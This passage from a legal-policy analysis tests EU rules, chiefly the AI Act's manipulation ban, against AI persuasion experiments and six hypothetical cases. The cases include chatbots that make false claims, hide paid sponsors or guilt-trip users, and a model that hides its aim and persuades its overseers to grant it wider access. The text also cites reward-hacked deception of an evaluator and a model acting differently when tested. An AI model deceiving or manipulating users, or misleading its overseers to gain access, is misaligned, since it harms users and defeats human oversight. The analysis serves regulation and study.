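| | Manipulation ban | Code of Practice on harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| What it regulates | Placing on the market, putting into service or using a system that manipulates people | The risk that a model could enable manipulation on a large scale |
| Who must act | Any provider or deployer | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk |
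| Means | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Persuasion, deception or personalised targeting |
| Harm | Significant harm to a person or group, actual or reasonably likely | Systemic risk to society |
| Result | Prohibition | Assessment, safeguards and reporting |
| Who enforces it | Mainly national authorities | The Commission, through the Act's duties on providers |
| Maximum fine for companies | 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million | 3% or €15 million, for breaching the Act's duties |

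In the savings example, an authority applying the ban would examine what the fund seller's chatbot did to customers. The Code would require the developer of the underlying model to ask, before any fund seller used it, whether the model could help someone mislead millions of savers or win over a finance minister. The definition includes persuasion itself, so the developer could not dismiss the risk merely because the model relied on facts. The reference to high-stakes decision-makers might also cover managers who decide whether to release a model, although the Code deals with loss of control separately.

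The Code depends heavily on each signatory's judgement, since companies define their own tiers and choose most of their own tests. A company is also unlikely to list as a risk its own decisions about what its models may argue. The small Llama model from the levers study is well below the Act's threshold for training compute. A campaign that used such a model to deceive voters would have no duties under the Code. The ban could still apply to the campaign, because it does not depend on a model's size.

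## The experimental findings put through the ban's tests

A persuasion experiment shows how far a system moves people, but not whether the manipulation ban would apply to it, because every condition of the ban must hold at once. Six cases cover the main kinds of influence that researchers have measured or that AI safety researchers fear:

- **Accurate advocate:** before a referendum, a campaign runs a chatbot that openly argues for a Yes vote and gives voters many true facts in a few minutes.
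- **Inaccurate advocate:** the same chatbot makes false claims about 30 per cent of the time, as in the most persuasive conversations of the levers study.
- **Shopping assistant:** a chatbot recommends products and hides the fact that some sellers pay for its recommendations.
- **Writing assistant:** a tool suggests phrases that favour one side of a social issue, and its users do not know about the slant.
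- **Companion app:** a chatbot friend makes users feel guilty when they say goodbye.
- **Model under review:** an AI developer's model hides its aim and talks the staff who oversee it into giving it access to more systems.

The table follows the European Commission's guidelines, which a court could reject. Bold type marks the condition that decides each case, and "disputed" marks a point on which lawyers could reasonably disagree.

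| Case | On the market or in use | Banned technique | Impaired decision | Significant harm, caused by the technique | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate advocate | Yes | Probably not (disputed) | **No (disputed)** | No | Not banned |
| Inaccurate advocate | Yes | Yes (disputed if nobody intended the errors) | Probably | **Probably not in politics (disputed)** | Not banned, unless the false claims concern something like medicine |
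| Shopping assistant | Yes | Probably (disputed) | Probably (disputed) | **Not for cheap goods, but possible for investments** | Depends on what it sells |
| Writing assistant | Yes | Disputed | **Probably not (disputed)** | No | Not banned |
| Companion app | Yes | Yes | Probably | **Yes, if users become seriously dependent (disputed)** | Banned in serious cases |
| Model under review | **Disputed** | Yes | Probably | Possible (disputed) | Probably not banned before release |

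### The two political advocates

The accurate advocate gives voters true information, states its aim and leaves them free to disagree, which is close to the Commission's description of lawful persuasion. A lawyer who wanted to ban it could argue that the technique is subliminal in the broad sense because users cannot tell how a stream of facts is affecting them. She could also argue that the chatbot exploits a mental shortcut because people respond to the number of claims without weighing them, though the experiments have not settled whether people do this.

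Even then, she would have to prove that the facts impaired voters' decisions. Showing that decisions changed is not enough, and the political experiments measured only change. Proving impairment requires an independent way to tell a good decision from a bad one, which few of the studies had. The quiz had right answers, and Sabour and colleagues designed one option to be the best, but nobody has such a standard for a vote on housing policy. An authority could test whether voters knew more about the policy after the conversation, but they probably would after talking to an accurate advocate, unless the advocate left out the main facts on the other side.

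The inaccurate advocate's false claims probably amount to a deceptive technique. The campaign might call them unintended errors by the model, but the Commission's leniency towards such errors does not extend to sensitive uses such as elections. The campaign would also struggle to call the errors unintended if it had seen its instructions make the model less accurate.

The causal link is harder to establish. False claims added no measurable persuasion in the levers study, so the campaign could argue that voters would have been persuaded just as much without them. That defence works for voters on average, but it would fail against a voter who could show that one invented statistic had changed her mind.

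The case then depends on harm. A voter misled by the chatbot about housing costs has suffered no clear physical, psychological or financial injury, and the argument that a group was harmed is untested. The subject matters more here than the technique. If the same chatbot persuaded people with diabetes to stop taking insulin, the harm would be physical and clearly significant.

### Assistants that hide an aim

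The shopping assistant does not fit the Commission's description of lawful persuasion because it does not explain its objectives. Whether that makes its technique deceptive is debatable, since each sentence it writes may be true and the user can look at the other products.

In the sponsored-books experiment, the persuasion clearly changed decisions. But the sponsored books were no worse on average, so the experiment could not show that people chose badly. Instead, an authority would have to rely on what the users did not know. Most noticed no bias, and the Commission expects an informed decision to include an understanding of the system's influence. That is probably enough to prove impairment, but the loss of a slightly better seven-dollar book is not significant harm.

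Most people in the experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues did not notice the writing assistant's influence, which fits the broad definition of "subliminal" but not the narrow one. But users of the writing assistant, unlike those of the shopping assistant, may never take a decision. The experiments measured attitudes, and it is doubtful that a changed survey answer counts as a decision.

The source of the slant may also matter. Franklin and colleagues count a system as aiming at an outcome if it could have acted differently, can recognise the outcome, predicts that its action will lead there and stands to gain from it. An assistant that only repeats a slant in its training data would probably not meet these conditions, so its provider could call the influence incidental. That defence works only against the charge of purposeful manipulation, because the Act does not require a subliminal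 technique to be purposeful. The case would be different if the user were a civil servant drafting a refusal of someone's disability benefit, because the slanted text would then be part of a decision that could cause another person significant harm.

### The companion app

A companion app that makes people feel guilty for leaving clearly uses a manipulative technique, even if they notice the guilt trip. Its lawyers could reply that staying in a conversation is not a decision in the Act's sense. But according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), a new Commission proposal states that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision", as the term is already understood under existing consumer rules. The Commission already uses consumer law to interpret the manipulation ban, so an authority could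 use this interpretation too.

Whether the ban applies again depends on harm. Ten extra minutes with a chatbot is trivial, but the Commission lists lasting dependence as an example of psychological harm. It is hard to show that one leads to the other. Krook doubts that the Act will prevent harm from conversations that each seem insignificant, for instance when a chatbot reinforces a person's low mood over months or years. He also cites a British man whose chatbot assured him that he would succeed in killing the Queen and that he and the chatbot would be "together forever" afterwards. The ban covers harm to other people, so such a case would qualify if the chatbot's technique was reasonably likely to contribute to the violence.

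The audit by De Freitas and colleagues would help an authority prove the technique but not the harm, since only the companies can see how long real people stay after a guilt-inducing reply and what happens to those who stay longest. For children, an authority could also use the related ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, but that ban also requires significant harm.

### The model under review

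The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, so it may not cover the model that misleads its overseers. A company still testing the model could claim this exclusion, but one that already uses it in its own business, for instance to write code, has probably put it into service, and the ban would then apply.

If the ban applies, the technique is the easiest element to establish. Franklin and colleagues count a system as deceptive when it misrepresents its goals or changes its behaviour because someone is checking it. In their simplest example, which involves no argument, researchers used human feedback to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a ball. The arm learned to place its hand between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to be holding the ball.

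Overseers who approve access based on a false impression have not made an informed decision. But the authority would judge the case by the average member of the targeted group, and a court might expect AI auditors to be harder to mislead than shoppers. The evidence from Anthropic's trial is mixed, since its agent influenced the analysts' intermediate choices much more than their final recommendation.

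The harm could be far worse than in any of the other cases, and it would fall on people who never spoke to the model. To show that this harm was reasonably likely, an authority would have to trace it from the model's argument to the approval, then to the model's later actions and the resulting injury. The authority would also be fining the company whose own staff the model had deceived. The fine would make sense only as a penalty for weak precautions, and it would come too late to undo whatever the model had done with its new access.

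### Small losses and a large total

The harm condition works oddly when a system takes a little from many people. Suppose 20 million people use a shopping assistant that hides its sponsors, and each of them buys ten products a year through it. Suppose also that it raises the share of sponsored choices by 39 percentage points, as the persuading chatbot did relative to the search page, and that each diverted purchase leaves the buyer €1.50 worse off through a higher price or lower quality. The average loss per person is

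10 × 0.39 × €1.50 ≈ €5.85 a year,

and the total is about €117 million.

Now suppose that the savings chatbot steers people who each have €10,000 to invest into a fund with annual charges 1.5 percentage points above those of a similar one. If the cheaper fund grows by 5 per cent a year after charges, each saver has this much less after 20 years:

€10,000 × (1.05²⁰ − 1.035²⁰) ≈ €6,635.

About 17,600 savers losing €6,635 each would together lose the same €117 million. An authority could probably treat that loss as significant for someone with €10,000, so the ban could apply, but it could hardly treat a loss of €5.85 as significant.

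According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission assesses harm by its severity, context and cumulative effects, scale and intensity, duration and reversibility, and the vulnerability of those affected. The shoppers' loss is high only on scale. Even a shopper whom the assistant misled on all ten purchases would lose only €15, so the case stays outside the ban unless a court treats the sum of these losses as one injury to a group.

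Losses of this kind do matter to legislators. In November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports the Commission's estimate that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer losses a year, including the value of lost time. That is about €30 for each of the EU's roughly 450 million residents. The Commission evidently thinks small losses justify a law, but it addresses them through consumer law and reserves the manipulation ban for serious harm.

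### Whether the ban misses its target

Of the six cases, only the companion app and a shopping assistant that sells something expensive are at all likely to fall under the ban. Critics can fairly say the ban misses the main mechanisms the experiments found. Chatbots changed political opinions by supplying many claims quickly, and they changed purchases by treating the options unequally. Neither method requires a hidden stimulus or emotional pressure. In Google DeepMind's public policy study, instructions to manipulate tripled the rate of manipulative cues without making the model more persuasive, so the law is strictest about the tactics that added least to persuasion.

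Part of this criticism treats effective influence as if it were wrongful influence. The Commission says the Article 5 bans on manipulation are meant to protect people from becoming "mere tools for achieving certain ends". A voter who hears twenty true facts from a chatbot that admits to campaigning has not become anyone's tool, and legislators never meant to ban argument. This reply is convincing for the chatbot that campaigns with accurate facts, but not for the shopping assistant, whose users were serving someone else's end without knowing it.

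The experiments may also understate what the banned tactics can do. Short conversations with paid adults are weak evidence of how a year of guilt and flattery would affect a lonely teenager, which is closer to the kind of harm the ban is meant to prevent.

The ban on deceptive techniques does cover false claims, and it matters most where those claims are what persuade people, as with conspiracy theories. For ordinary political positions, it would make what voters hear more accurate without greatly reducing how much their views change.

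Freedom of expression is another reason for legislators not to restrict argument. Article 11 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information. This right belongs to the campaign that runs a chatbot and the voters who talk to it, though not to the chatbot itself. Any restriction must be necessary and proportionate, and a law against giving voters too many true facts would probably fail that test. A rule requiring disclosure of sponsors is easier to defend because it adds information without removing any argument.

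### What other EU rules cover

Industry makes a broader argument against new rules. According to European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, Apple, Google and TikTok all told the Commission that existing law already deals with manipulative design. The think tank sees only "surface appeal" in this claim, and the answer differs from case to case:

| Rule | Cases it could cover | Main limit |
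|---|---|---|
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Shopping assistant, companion app | Only dealings between businesses and consumers |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Manipulative design on online platforms | Does not apply to practices under consumer or data protection law |
| Political advertising regulation | Both advocates, when they deliver political advertising | Identifies the sponsor but does not regulate accuracy |
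| AI Act, Article 50 | Any chatbot | Reveals that it is a machine, not whose aims it serves |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposal) | Shopping assistant, companion app | Not yet law, and limited to consumer dealings |
| KIDS Act (proposal) | Companion apps that minors can use | Not yet law, and limited to minors |

Consumer law closes most of the gap for the shopping assistant. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a practice need only be likely to influence an average consumer's decision. Nobody has to prove that it did, or that the loss was significant. The directive also lists search results that do not disclose paid placement among the practices that are always unfair. A company that ran the sponsored-books chatbot commercially in the EU without labels would probably already be breaking the law.

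The Digital Services Act's rule against manipulative interfaces adds less than its wording suggests. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that it binds only online platforms and leaves out practices that consumer law and data protection law already cover. An online platform stores its users' content and spreads it to the public, so a chatbot that writes private replies does not clearly qualify. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would extend a similar prohibition to every trader with an online interface, but the European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it.

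For the companion app, the proposal might achieve more than the manipulation ban. It would require products that encourage compulsive use to let users switch off certain features that simulate a relationship, such as persistent prompts to keep talking. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that the authorities that enforce the AI Act would enforce this duty against AI companies. National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* adds that an authority would not have to show that a breach of the new rules was likely to distort an average consumer's decision.

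Critics object that an off-switch leaves users to protect themselves. In The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, the Belgian MEP Kathleen Van Brempt argues that these apps are designed to undermine the choice that the switch requires. Her group wants addictive features to stay off until the user explicitly turns them on. The experiments give her some support, since people who were warned about the writing assistant were just as easily swayed. But none of these studies tested a switch, which removes the influence instead of warning about it.

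The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would give children stronger protection. Companion apps and general chatbots open to minors could not simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). Providers would face the problem Krook raises, because they would have to test before release for a harm that may take months to appear. According to techUK's *The Digital Fairness Act*, the KIDS Act would take priority where the two proposals overlap.

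The regulation on political advertising requires labels and information about who paid, so it could cover a campaign's chatbot. It does much less about a company that trains its own model to favour one side without selling advertisements. The writing assistant and the model under review also fall largely outside these rules. The Code of Practice requires its signatories to assess large-scale manipulation, but it gives the user of a slanted writing tool no claim against anyone.

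### Proposed remedies

A French report published in November 2026, *Protéger sans empêcher* ("protecting without preventing"), contains many of the remedies under discussion. A commission within France's AI and Digital Council (CIANum), an advisory body, delivered it to President Emmanuel Macron on 10 November. Vidal's *IA générative* describes a group of nine experts, led by the AI researcher Serena Villata and the psychiatrists Amine Benyamina and Raphaël Gaillard, who held 55 hearings and made 18 recommendations. The commission does not want a general ban on chatbots. Lui's *Édito IA* notes that the proposals have no legal force and that some depend on European coordination.

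The commission goes furthest on emotional attachment. According to ABC Color's *Usar chatbots para redactar podría reducir un 55% las facultades cognitivas* (2026), it wants to prohibit interfaces that simulate empathy, guilt, jealousy or a one-sided emotional relationship to create attachment or commercial dependence, and to class them as unfair commercial practices. The law would then cover the companion app without proof of significant harm. KultureGeek's *Une commission veut encadrer les chatbots IA en France* describes a milder rule, under which features that simulate human emotions would be off by default. The difference matters because a ban on simulated empathy could also affect a chatbot that responds kindly to someone in distress.

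De Freitas and colleagues found guilt-inducing replies in products already on sale, which supports a rule on guilt. Google DeepMind's study found no sign that guilt works, but a ban would still burden honest companies very little.

#### Duties of accuracy

A duty of accuracy would require developers or campaigns to take reasonable steps to keep their chatbots' claims true. The expert comparison offers a good reason for such a duty, since participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up. The levers study suggests the duty is feasible, because one form of training made models more accurate with almost no change in persuasiveness. According to ABC Color, the French commission warns that 34 per cent of AI answers to Scottish voters at the last elections contained wrong information.

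The remedy would do little about a campaign that can make its case with facts, and nothing about the shopping assistant, which mostly misled by leaving things out. Enforcement would also need care, because the automated ratings in the levers study agreed with professional fact-checkers well enough to be used for comparing thousands of conversations, but not well enough to justify punishing a company for one disputed sentence.

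#### Limits on persuasive models

The levers study gives only partial support for a rule against training models specifically to persuade. Choosing among replies with a reward model made the small Llama model much more persuasive but helped the commercial models very little. The commercial models gained more from a simple instruction to use facts and evidence, which anyone can type. A rule on training would miss this easier method, and it could not stop people who train openly available models in private.

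A limit on the length and speed of AI replies would fit the evidence on political opinions better. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, though they did not test length and speed separately. But the limit would also shorten answers for people who want a long explanation, and applying it to political arguments would directly raise the free-expression problem.

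ABC Color quotes the French commission's claim that AI is 50 per cent more persuasive than a press article, but this is weak support for either kind of limit. The claim resembles the levers study's finding that a conversation moved opinion 41 to 52 per cent more than a 200-word message. If the claim comes from that study, the comparison was with a message the same model wrote, not a press article, and the advantage soon faded.

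#### Disclosure of sponsors and aims

KultureGeek reports that the French commission would forbid hidden advertising in chatbots' answers and require clear labels on commercially influenced content. It would also let users see what a chatbot has inferred about their health, politics or finances, contest those inferences and refuse their commercial use. The Digital Fairness Act has a rule for shopping agents, software that can conclude contracts for the user. William Fry explains that if an agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract or has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and get the buyer's confirmation, even if the buyer had told it to act alone. The rule would not cover chatbots that only make recommendations, or financial services, so it would not protect the woman with savings.

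In experiments, neither the "Sponsored" labels on books nor the labels on AI-written political messages clearly weakened the persuasion. But some people gave up their book once they learned which ones were sponsored, so some do want to know. Disclosure is also simple for an authority to check.

The concealing version of the book chatbot described the unsponsored books more fully and persuaded fewer people. This suggests that requiring an assistant to describe competing options with similar care, including their drawbacks, might weaken steering more than a label does. Turner's proposal that an AI agent should state the alternatives to each choice it makes applies the same idea to professional work. Nobody has yet tested either as a remedy.

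#### Audits

The French commission wants independent evaluations of chatbots before release and regular checks afterwards. In the evaluations, companies would have to show that their models do not exploit users' vulnerabilities. Boursorama's *IA générative* (2026) adds that authorities and accredited researchers would have access to data on the models' training, use and income. This proposal addresses the largest gap in the evidence, because outsiders have had no good way to learn whether chatbots steer people in ordinary use.

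Auditors who count manipulative cues would miss tactics such as charm and changing the subject, and a model may behave differently in a pre-release test if it recognises the test. Kalla's eight-week randomised experiment is a better template for audits, and a regulator could require companies to run something similar with their own users.

An auditor should rely as little as possible on what the model under review writes about itself. The hidden instructions, the behaviour that training rewarded and the record of what the system did are harder for the model to explain away. William Fry notes that under the Digital Fairness Act, courts and authorities could order companies to disclose evidence of how an online practice works, subject to protection for trade secrets. That power would expose a sponsor named in a shopping assistant's system prompt, but it covers only commercial practices and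 would not extend to an AI developer's internal safety reviews.
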